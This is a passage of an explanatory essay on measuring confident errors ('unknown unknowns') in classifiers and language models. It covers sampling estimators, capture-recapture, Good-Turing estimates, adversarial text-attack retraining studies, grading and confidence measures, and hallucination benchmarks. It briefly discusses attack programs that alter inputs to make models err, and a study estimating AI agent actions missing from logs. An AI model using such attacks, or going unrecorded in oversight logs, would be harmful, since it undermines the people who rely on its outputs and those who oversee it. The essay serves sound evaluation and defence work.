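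A guarantee that protects a classifier from meaningless changes can also make it miss meaningful ones. Suppose a classifier correctly reads a handwritten 1 and provably gives the same answer for every image within a distance of 0.4. If adding a short stroke at a distance of 0.3 turns the digit into a 7, the classifier must call the 7 a 1. A smaller guaranteed distance would avoid this error but leave the classifier vulnerable to meaningless changes beyond that distance. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against meaningless changes made classifiers less accurate on images whose class had really changed.

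As with the review "The plot is never dull", the third condition would remove this image from the test, and the error shows up only when someone relabels the image. Searching for changed predictions misses such errors because the prediction stays the same, so someone has to look at the altered images.

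## What a count of unknown unknowns measures

The number of unknown unknowns a tester finds is the right measure for comparing two searches of the same predictions, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of how often the model goes wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions and 20 of them are unknown unknowns, a rate of 0.2%. If a tester finds 15, 5 remain. A tester who stopped earlier might have found 8 and left 12, although the model's error rate would be the same. In practice, the tester knows only the number found.

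### Reading pages at random

The direct way to measure how common an error is in use is to check a random sample of real predictions. For rare errors, this takes an impractical number of labels. In Attenberg and colleagues' hate-speech example, only about one page in 20,000 is hate speech that the classifier misses. (Their paper gives the classifier a "95% error rate", an obvious slip for 95% accuracy.)

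Even 20,000 labels would not give a usable estimate. The sample would have a 37% chance of containing no missed pages, and if it contained one, the true rate could still be several times higher or lower than the estimate. For errors this rare, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of errors found. Reducing it to 20% requires finding 25 missed pages, which would take about 500,000 labels.

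### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues designed a game that finds errors much faster. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 1 cent for every five web addresses plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page contained.

The first version didn't work well because players had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately and awarded provisional points. Some players cheated by submitting random addresses and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

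Splitting the game by type of error made this kind of cheating harder, because in the task for missed hate speech the program could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly recognized as hate speech. In the final version, players got a larger bonus the more confident the classifier was in its mistake, and a small bonus for a page it had labelled correctly but with little confidence.

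For comparison, students checked a stratified sample of pages for each of two classifiers. The researchers divided the range of scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each, so low-confidence pages made up a larger share of the sample than they do in use. For adult content, 25% of the players' submissions were errors, compared with 16% of the sampled pages. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%.

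The errors also differed in kind. In a quarter of the errors the players found, the classifier had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors in the stratified sample were near misses.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors the players found had anything in common. They trained a new model on these errors alone, to tell the offensive pages that the classifier had missed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The new model did well on errors it had not seen, so the errors followed some pattern. A model trained on the stratified sample did less well on other pages from that sample, and each model did badly on the other's pages. The researchers conclude that the game reveals whole areas that the classifier gets wrong. I am a little more cautious, because a player who has found one page that pays has good reason to look for more like it, and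 the resulting collection will have a pattern even if such pages are rare on the web.

None of these percentages estimates how common the errors are. Players saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the pages they tried and dropped are missing from the total. A larger bonus or more skilful players would have changed the 27% without any change in the classifier. Attenberg and colleagues note that the 16% is much higher than the classifier's natural error rate.

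A total can also mix errors from different sources. Vandenhof and Law count errors that crowd workers found in the test set together with errors that workers created by rewriting texts. Both kinds are real mistakes by the model, but no user sent the rewritten texts. The researchers had also discarded a cluster of training data so there would be enough errors to find.

Newer searches raise the same problem. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for questions that language models get wrong, attributes high error rates on its questions to intrinsic weaknesses in the models. Those weaknesses may well be real, but a program that looks for hard questions will produce a high error rate however well the models do on ordinary ones. The paper also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (correlation 0.864), and it treats the number of clusters as a sign of how varied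 a model's failures are. Some of that correlation would arise simply because a larger set of errors usually contains more kinds.

### What to divide by

Even a tester who knows every true label has to choose a denominator to calculate a rate. This invented table sorts 10,000 pages by what they contain and what a classifier predicts.

| Page contains | Confident "harmless" | Unsure "harmless" | Unsure "hate speech" | Confident "hate speech" | Total |
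|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 12 | 8 | 30 | 150 | 200 |
| Nothing harmful | 9,000 | 500 | 240 | 60 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,012 | 508 | 270 | 210 | 10,000 |

The classifier makes 320 errors, and 72 of them are unknown unknowns: 12 hate speech pages it missed and 60 false alarms. If the critical class is "harmless", only the 12 missed pages count as unknown unknowns.

| Divided by | All 72 | The 12 missed pages |
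|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.72% | 0.12% |
| Confident predictions (for the 12, only confident "harmless" ones) | 0.78% | 0.13% |
| All errors | 22.5% | 3.75% |
| Pages with hate speech | not applicable | 6% |

The number of high-confidence errors divided by the number of inputs shows how often these errors will occur in use. Their share of all errors is the fraction that a review of low-confidence cases would miss.

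Unknown unknowns can make up a larger share of errors after a model improves. Suppose a developer corrects 200 of the 240 low-confidence false alarms. Total errors fall from 320 to 120, and the share that are unknown unknowns rises from 22.5% to 60%, although their number stays the same.

The 6% is the most useful figure for predicting how the classifier will perform on another website. If hate speech were ten times rarer there and the classifier treated each kind of page as before, the missed pages would fall from 0.12% to 0.012% of all pages, but they would still be 6% of the pages with hate speech.

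### Correcting for a lopsided sample

A stratified sample can give a fair estimate if the tester weights the results. Suppose the tester draws 100 pages from each of the four prediction groups in the table and finds 0, 2, 89 and 29 errors. The raw error rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%, against a true rate of 3.2%. To correct it, the tester multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size:

estimated errors = Σₕ Nₕ · (eₕ / nₕ),

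where Nₕ is the number of pages in group h, nₕ the number checked and eₕ the number of errors found. This gives 0 + 10 + 240 + 61 = 311, close to the true 320.

The estimate is good for errors in general but poor for the 12 missed pages that matter most. A sample of 100 from the 9,012 confident "harmless" predictions has about an 87% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, the tester estimates 90 missed pages instead of 12, because each sampled page represents about 90. The method is right on average, but a single estimate is likely to be far off. By the rule of three, a sample with no errors is compatible with as many as 270 missed pages.

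Importance-weighted sampling gives each input its own chance of selection. If the tester makes n draws from N inputs and q(x) is the chance of drawing input x each time, the estimate is

error rate = (1/n) Σᵢ errorᵢ / (N · q(xᵢ)),

where errorᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An input with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much.

Existing schemes of this kind base the chances of selection on the model's score. Attenberg and colleagues object that with a good model, it may take millions of samples from the confident predictions to find one error. Information other than the score can help find errors. Suppose a list of slurs marks 500 of the 9,012 confident "harmless" pages, including 10 of the 12 missed ones. If each marked page is ten times as likely to be drawn as an unmarked one, 500 draws find almost four missed pages on average, compared with 0.7 from uniform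 sampling.

The weights work only if the tester knows every input's chance of selection and all of those chances are above zero. Nobody knows how likely a player in the game was to submit a particular page, so no weighting can turn the 27% into an error rate for the web.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Two incomplete searches can together give an estimate of what both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, discusses a formula suggested by the mathematician Pólya. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c errors are on both lists, the total is approximately

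e ≈ ab/c.

Suppose two proofreaders check the same text, which contains e errors. The first finds a errors, the second finds b, and c errors are on both lists. The second proofreader therefore found c/a of the first one's errors. If the second found the same share of all the errors, then c/a ≈ b/e, so e ≈ ab/c. With lists of 30 and 20 errors and 12 in common, the estimated total is 50. The two lists contain 38 different errors, so about 12 remain unfound.

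Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. When two searches for a classifier's errors use the same test set, the errors are easy to match because each belongs to a particular input. By contrast, when testers describe software defects in words, they may not notice that two descriptions refer to the same defect, which makes the counted overlap too small and the estimate too high.

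The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The searches must be independent, and every error must be about equally easy to find. Suppose there are 50 confident errors, of which 25 are white dogs and 25 are scattered. Each search has an 80% chance of finding any given white dog and a 10% chance of finding any given scattered error. On average, each search finds 22.5 errors, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 31. Together, the searches have found about 29 different errors, so the tester would conclude that two or three remain, when the true number is about 21.

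Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the final state raised this to 269. But in a simulation with three logs, when losses were made a fifth more common for actions that this record couldn't show, the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, and the intervals were barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that a tester has to check the method's assumptions by examining how the records were produced, because the estimate doesn't show when they fail.

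Software engineers have used the method for decades to decide when to stop inspecting a program, but according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, few studies compared the estimates with the actual number of defects. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* notes that the estimates also cover only unknown bugs of a known kind, since nobody could count a type of security flaw before someone had thought of it.

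Methods for counting unseen species have so far been used in machine learning mostly to study errors in data. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) adapts them to estimate how many errors remain after fallible crowd workers have cleaned a dataset. Theodoro cites a 2026 project that applied capture–recapture to wrong labels, using language models to search for them. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a plain count.

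### The chance of meeting a new kind of error

The number of errors left may matter less than how often people will encounter them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, observe that ten defects in an obscure menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. They use an estimate that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n random observations include s kinds seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately s/n.

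Removing one observation from the sample leaves none of its kind only if that kind occurred once. This is true of s of the n observations, so s/n is roughly how often one more observation will be of a new kind.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new when only some observations, such as errors, are of interest. Suppose a tester checks 2,000 random confident predictions from a model in use and finds 30 errors: 12 on white dogs, eight on brown dogs, four on dogs in snow and six that are each unlike any other. The overall error rate is 1.5%, and the chance that the next confident prediction is an error of a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Correcting the three familiar kinds would therefore leave about a fifth of the errors.

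The estimate s/n is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it an upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the mean estimate was 0.293 and the true value was 0.277. The estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of the samples, so a developer relying on a single sample would often have underestimated the risk.

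The observations must also be a random sample from real use. A list with one entry per bug isn't enough, because it doesn't record how often each bug occurs. If the errors come from a deliberate search, their frequencies reflect the search rather than real use. For a classifier, someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. Counting "white chihuahua" and "white poodle" as separate kinds produces more singletons and raises the estimate. If every photograph is its own kind, all 30 errors are singletons and the estimate equals the error rate.

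Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply related reasoning to gaps in training data. They estimate how much of a model's use falls in situations with fewer than five examples. The estimate was about 95% both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They calculate it as the share of examples that belong to such rare situations, so it depends heavily on how finely they divide the data. It measures how sparse the data are, not how often the model is wrong, since a model may well be right about a situation it has rarely seen.

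### Does retraining remove the errors?

Lippmann and colleagues used counts of unknown unknowns to judge whether retraining had made models safer. Their procedure had four steps:

1. An attack program altered texts, and the researchers collected the model's confident errors.
2. People or a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, proposed explanations for these errors and then suggested other weaknesses the model might have.
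3. They wrote new labelled texts to target both, and the researchers retrained the model with them. The new texts equalled about 2% of the original training set.
4. The attack program altered the test texts afresh for each retrained model, and the researchers counted the confident errors.

After retraining, accuracy on the unaltered texts stayed within about one percentage point of its earlier level. The counts refer to altered texts. The program attacks each model separately, so the counts before and after retraining come from different texts. This fairly tests the model against an attacker who adapts, but it doesn't show whether the retrained model would get the earlier texts right. On film reviews, the program changed 4.6% of the words for the original BERT model and 7.6% for the one retrained on machine-written texts. Changing more words also makes it more likely that some true labels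 changed.

The largest drop was on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that a model has to classify as equivalent or not, where texts written by people reduced the number of unknown unknowns from 952 to 418. One participant had noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turns a date into a Bible verse, which the language model missed. But when the program introduced misspellings instead of substituting words, the count fell only from 936 to 802. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, several participants had not fully understood the task, and texts written by people raised the count from 1,923 to 2,028.

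The paper's introduction reports average reductions of 22.37% with machine-written texts and 15.78% with texts written by people, but its results section reports 23.43% and 21.68%. Averaging the twelve percentage reductions in the main table reproduces the second pair. Adding up all the errors before calculating the reductions gives 22.4% and 15.4%, because the large QNLI counts then have more weight. The advantage of machine-written texts is therefore about two or seven percentage points, depending on the method of averaging.

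An appendix helps to show whether the errors disappeared or only fell below the confidence threshold, because it gives each model's accuracy under attack. If those percentages apply to the full test sets, they yield these totals for BERT under word substitution:

| Task | Training texts added | All errors under attack | Unknown unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | none | 1,556 | 952 |
| MRPC | machine-written | 1,425 | 851 |
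| MRPC | written by people | 1,501 | 418 |
| Film reviews | none | 11,228 | 1,882 |
| Film reviews | machine-written | 11,195 | 1,241 |
| Film reviews | written by people | 10,099 | 1,518 |
| QNLI | none | 4,976 | 1,923 |
| QNLI | machine-written | 4,825 | 1,536 |
| QNLI | written by people | 4,650 | 2,028 |

On MRPC, texts written by people removed 534 unknown unknowns but only 55 errors. Most of the improvement therefore consists of errors that the model still makes, but with less confidence. The gap was larger for the machine-written film reviews, which removed 641 unknown unknowns but only 33 errors. On QNLI, texts written by people reduced total errors by 326, while the number of unknown unknowns rose.

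In all three tasks, the retrained model with fewer unknown unknowns made more errors overall, so which source of training texts looks better depends on whether one counts all errors or only unknown unknowns. With misspellings, the two counts rank the sources differently in two of the three tasks. The error totals are only a rough guide because the appendix is not fully consistent. For the original model on MRPC, the accuracy figures imply that 88% of the attacks succeeded, but the reported success rate is 72%.

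In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Lippmann and colleagues created gaps in a simpler model by removing film reviews with certain opinion words from its training data. They wrote their own descriptions of the gaps and had a language model write reviews to fill them. For one such model, unknown unknowns fell from 4,607 to 1,201, but the attack program's success rate fell only from 75% to 73%. Some of the drop in unknown unknowns was unrelated to the gap, since the count also fell by 55% for a model trained on the complete data.

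Fewer confident errors can still be a benefit, and Han and colleagues count it as a success when retraining turns unknown unknowns into known unknowns. But this helps only if the model remains confident when it is right. If retraining lowers all its scores, reviewers will have to check many more correct predictions along with the errors. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the original and retrained models at the same review workload, for example by sending each model's least confident 20% of predictions to a person and counting the errors among the other 80%.

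## Confident wrong answers in language models

Unlike a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a language model can answer a question in any words. The threshold definition still works if each of its conditions has a counterpart for text. The counterpart of a wrong label is an answer that a grader judges wrong after comparing it with a reference answer. Confidence comes from one of several measures, which can give different results for the same answer. A reworded question must have the same correct answer as the original.

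### Grading free text

A simple grader looks for the exact reference answer in the reply, so it rejects "USA" if the reference is "United States". Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found this method inadequate, especially for models tuned to follow instructions. They discarded apparent errors that contained a synonym of the correct answer or closely resembled it. These and similar filters removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. The researchers call the filters very harsh, so they probably removed some real errors too.

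In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each in Arabic and in English. Their grader also accepts alternative names, which in a pilot raised the number of English questions counted as known from 6 to 30 out of 200. Two independent judges who regraded samples by meaning still found the grader wrong on 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, mostly because it had rejected correct ones.

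Marking correct answers as wrong inflates the count of unknown unknowns, because models are usually more confident when they are right. Suppose a model confidently answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A grader that rejects 5% of the correct answers adds about 48 false errors to the 50 real ones. Wrong reference answers distort the count in the same way that wrong labels do in other test sets.

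A language model can do the grading instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. The grader sorts replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted. Classifiers have no equivalent of a partially correct answer, so anyone counting unknown unknowns in language models has to decide whether a confident "25" is an error.

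### Five measures of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers derive confidence from these probabilities, from repeated answers or from what the model writes about its own certainty:

- **Token probability** is the probability of the first token of the answer.
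- **Probability gap** is the probability of the most likely first token minus that of the runner-up.
- **Agreement across samples** is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning. If a share pₘ of the answers has meaning m, the entropy is −Σₘ pₘ log₂ pₘ, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing.
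- **Stated confidence** is the percentage the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.

One of Simhi and colleagues' test questions asks which ocean the Java Trench is part of (the Indian Ocean). Suppose a model answers "Pacific Ocean", and ten more samples give "Pacific Ocean" four times, "The Pacific" three times, "It's in the Pacific" twice and "Indian Ocean" once. Assume also that the token probabilities match each answer's share of the ten samples, and that the model states a confidence of 60%.

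| Measure | Value | High confidence at τ = 0.65? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "Pacific" | 0.40 | no |
| Gap between "Pacific" and "The" | 0.10 | no |
| Agreement on the exact wording | 0.40 | no |
| Agreement on the meaning | 0.90 | yes |
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 bits | needs a threshold of its own |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | no |

The answer is an unknown unknown if the tester measures agreement on meaning, but a known unknown by the other measures with a 0.65 threshold. Token probability is low here only because the model has several ways to write "Pacific". Token probability can also be misleadingly high. For example, a model might begin every answer to a question about a mountain with "Mount" at a probability of 0.99 but name a different mountain each time. Simhi and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by skipping openers such as "The" and "answer" when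 they look for the first token.

Their printed formula for semantic entropy also differs from the one above because it averages −log p over the meanings without weighting them by how common they are. With natural logarithms, that gives 1.20 for a nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split, so the even split would count as more certain. The weighted formula gives 0.47 bits and 1 bit, so the even split counts as less certain, as it should.

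### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it answered the question correctly in all six attempts, after seeing three example questions with answers. They then put different text before the same question and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

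In October, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) expanded the February study with more kinds of prompt. It tested small open models from 2024 on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first round, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate. Of the questions they knew, the models got between 3.7% and 13.9% wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. The researchers graded by exact match, and when they read 40 of the apparent errors, only one was correct.

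A question's correct answer shouldn't change when only the prompt around it does, but one prompt might be an exception. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Alice is the smarter one, Bob only needs to pass, and Bob answers the questions. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore be writing what Bob would have written. But prompts that asked for truthful answers caused nearly as many errors. On Natural Questions, Llama's error rate was 11.9% with those prompts and 13.9% with the Alice and Bob prompt. The October figures on confidence also come from ordinary requests for help, which human raters considered neutral.

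To decide which errors count as certain, the researchers choose the threshold T that minimizes

(errors with certainty above T) + (correct answers with certainty below T).

They use equal numbers of errors and correct answers. An invented example with 100 of each shows why this matters:

| Threshold | Errors above it | Correct answers below it | Sum | Sum with 900 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
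| 0.3 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | **45** | 245 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 415 |

With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the best of these thresholds is 0.5, and 20% of the errors count as certain. With nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones, the best threshold falls to 0.3, and the share of certain errors rises to 45%. Simhi and colleagues saw the same effect in their data and used equal numbers to avoid exaggerating their finding.

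In February, they reported that 10% to 40% of these errors were above the threshold, and in October they reported 9% to 43%. The share depends heavily on how certainty is measured. On Natural Questions, 39.6% of the errors made by the base version of Mistral-7B were high-certainty according to token probability, but only 20.0% were according to semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the figures were 17.6% and 11.2%.

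These percentages are weaker evidence of high confidence than they seem. A threshold chosen this way will usually leave some errors above it unless every correct answer is more certain than every error. The threshold can also be low in absolute terms. For Mistral in one setting it was 0.5, so an error at 0.55 counted as certain even though it would be a known unknown at τ = 0.65. The result for Mistral's instruction-tuned version is stronger evidence, because about 20% of its errors in that setting had a token probability of 0.9 or higher.

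High-certainty errors also tend to recur on the same questions. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, an average of 40.6% of the questions that had such an error under either of two prompt settings had one under both. For randomly chosen errors, the figure was 13.6%. Asking a question again in different words would therefore miss many high-certainty errors.

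### Why this is only part of the problem

Simhi and colleagues' category is narrower than unknown unknowns because it requires the model to know the answer. If a model has never learned a fact and confidently makes up an answer, the error fits the threshold definition but not theirs. The white dog would not qualify either, since a model that classifies by colour has never learned to recognize white dogs.

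The errors the study excludes are far more numerous than those it counts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 7,038 of the Natural Questions correctly in all six attempts and 14,739 in none. When prompted with ordinary requests for help, it got 10.6% of the first group wrong, or about 750 questions. The study's certain errors all come from groups like these 750, which are about a twentieth as many as the questions the model never got right. The 9–43% range therefore can't be used to work out what share of all a model's errors are unknown unknowns. The figures also imply that certain errors are a much smaller share of the questions a model knew, between about 0.6% and 4% for base Mistral.

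The narrower category is useful in practice because, if a model holds the right answer internally, it may be possible to get the model to produce it. The researchers tested this with steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. They calculated the average difference between activations for correct answers and for errors, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions but only 5–7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The gap supports their way of separating the two groups, although most errors in both remained.

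Declining to answer when certainty is low does little to prevent confident errors, whether or not the model has learned the correct answer. Simhi and colleagues had more success with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize errors from the model's activations. Training the probe on extra examples of confident errors improved it further, but it still missed some.

### When the definition is somewhere else

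A model can also be confidently wrong because it hasn't seen the relevant part of a document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer if anyone uses the Trademarks without permission. Under the contract's definition, this duty doesn't cover a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when given only the clause, but right when also given the definition.

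Wu and Xiao wrote multiple-choice questions of this kind about real contracts, online communities, software documentation, and invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but the answer keys may be wrong because a language model drafted them. Two other models both supported the key on 18 of 20 sampled questions about the invented vocabularies, 13 of 20 about contracts, and 3 of 20 about online communities. The questions about invented vocabularies therefore provide the best evidence.

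Common words with a new meaning caused the most errors. Unlike made-up words, they give the reader no sign that a definition is missing. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about such words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense.

Wu and Xiao use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether a model's confidence helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. For example, if two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.2, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the wrong answer is more uncertain in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that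 every wrong answer is more uncertain than every right one.

For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence both predicted errors weakly on the invented vocabularies, with AUROCs of 0.616 and 0.617. On common words with new meanings, the AUROCs were 0.557 and 0.463, which is roughly chance. On a larger set of these questions, the model made 229 errors. It repeated 93 of them in all ten samples, and a majority vote would have left 142 uncorrected.

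Jev, the cheap model that judged pairs of AI responses in an earlier example, reports a confidence score with each answer. This score was more useful once Jev had a definition. The table shows how well the score separated Jev's errors from its correct answers.

| Questions about | AUROC without a definition | AUROC with a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies | 0.643 | 0.815 |
| Contracts | 0.636 | 0.868 |

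The definitions in this test were short explanations that a model had drafted from the source. Wu and Xiao point out that the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong. The remaining errors may have been easier to detect, so the improvement doesn't prove that Jev became better at judging its own answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't measure how many unknown unknowns a model has. If a model's errors all have a confidence of 0.90 and its correct answers all have 0.95, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but every error is an unknown unknown at τ = 0.65. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.4 has an AUROC of 0.5 and no unknown unknowns at the same threshold. Wu and Xiao's results show that confidence is a poor guide to which answers to check, but they don't show how many errors are above a given threshold.

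A model's internal activations may contain better signals. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models' activations just before they answered, and it separated facts the models could recall from facts they couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. This was an easier test because it left out facts that a model got right only some of the time. It also concerned facts missing from the model's memory. If a contract clause instead relies on an unusual definition without hinting at it, the activations may contain no sign of that definition.

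Whether the model made a mistake depends on what it should have known. With the definition removed from the input, "yes, report the similar name" is a reasonable reading of the clause alone. A tester who judges answers by the whole contract will still mark it wrong, and it would mislead a distributor who relied on it. A careful lawyer would notice the capital letter in "Trademarks" and ask for the definition, but the multiple-choice format didn't allow that reply.

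### Scoring guesses instead of confidence

Some tests let the model decline to answer instead of measuring its confidence. Models differ greatly in how often they decline. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, one OpenAI model declined 52% of the questions and another declined 1%.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a test of this type. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, with no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, its net score is

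100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A wrong answer lowers a model's score by as much as a right answer raises it. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

The "hallucination rate" is a separate figure,

i / (p + i + a).

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get fully right. Correct answers aren't in the denominator, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, even though only one model answered more questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

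Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers on the revised AA-Omniscience benchmark, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists its accuracy as 79% and its net score as 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that answers far fewer questions correctly but declines more often.

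| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Partially correct or declined | 9 | 68 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 13% | 38% |

Both models give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but its answers are almost three times as likely to be wrong. The lowest hallucination rates on the results page were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next with 8%, so a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge.

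None of these figures is a count of unknown unknowns, because the test doesn't record how confident the model was. Answering raises the net score on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, as with a confidence target of 0.5. A model that follows this rule will give some answers with a confidence of 0.55, and many of them will be wrong. These errors raise its hallucination rate but would be known unknowns at τ = 0.65.

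How often a model declines to answer also depends on factors that have little to do with confidence, such as the language of the question. Aijaz and colleagues measured how often five models replied with something like "I don't know" to questions about facts they had not learned. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 51.5% of such facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English, and the other four models also did so more often in Arabic. A test based on these replies would make Llama look far more confident in its errors in English than in Arabic, even if its token probabilities were similar in both languages.
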